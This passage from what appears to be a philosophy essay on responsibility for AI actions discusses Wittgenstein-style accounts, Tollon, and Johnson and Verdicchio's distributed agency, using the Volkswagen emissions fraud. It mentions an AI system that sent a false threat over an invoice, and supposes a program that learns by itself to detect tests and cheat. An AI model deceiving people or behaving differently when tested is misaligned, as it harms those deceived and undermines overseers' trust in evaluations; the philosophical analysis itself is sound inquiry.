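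*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) recommends a related approach to words such as "mind" and "consciousness". Following Wittgenstein, it suggests that a description of how people use such words in practical life leaves nothing out. This works less well for "agent", since engineers, lawyers and philosophers use the word differently, and a judge couldn't tell from a description of those uses which one to follow.

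Tollon's view risks getting the explanation backwards. We usually hold someone responsible for breaking a window because they broke it. We couldn't give that reason if whether they broke it depended on our holding them responsible. The view also has trouble with the toddler who broke the vase, since nobody holds him responsible. Tollon could answer that there are standards for ascribing responsibility well, such as whether the party understood what it was doing. But then facts about the party mostly determine who is responsible, and we still have to find out which party they are facts about.

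### One action with several contributors

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue instead that when people act with technology, the agency belongs to a combination of user, designer and artefact rather than to any one of them. The people supply the intentions, and the artefact helps cause what happens. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, likewise reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

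Johnson and Verdicchio's example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which became public in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The software didn't intend to deceive anyone, but without it nobody could have carried out this fraud in millions of cars. It would be misleading to attribute the fraud to the software alone or to leave the software out.

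The combined account works well for the Volkswagen case because people at the company wanted the cars to pass the tests by cheating. In the invoice case, nobody wanted a false threat, so the humans in the combination don't supply the intention behind it. The AI system chose between a polite reminder and a lie, which makes the threat unlike an accident such as a brake failure, though the account could treat it as one.

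Suppose Volkswagen's engineers had only trained a program to pass emissions tests, and the program had found out by itself how to recognise a test and cheat. The same company, engineers and software would have contributed to the same pollution, but the program would have thought of the cheating, whereas in the real case people did. An account that assigns the fraud to the company, engineers and software together doesn't distinguish the two cases, yet a prosecutor deciding whether to charge the engineers with fraud would need to know which had happened.
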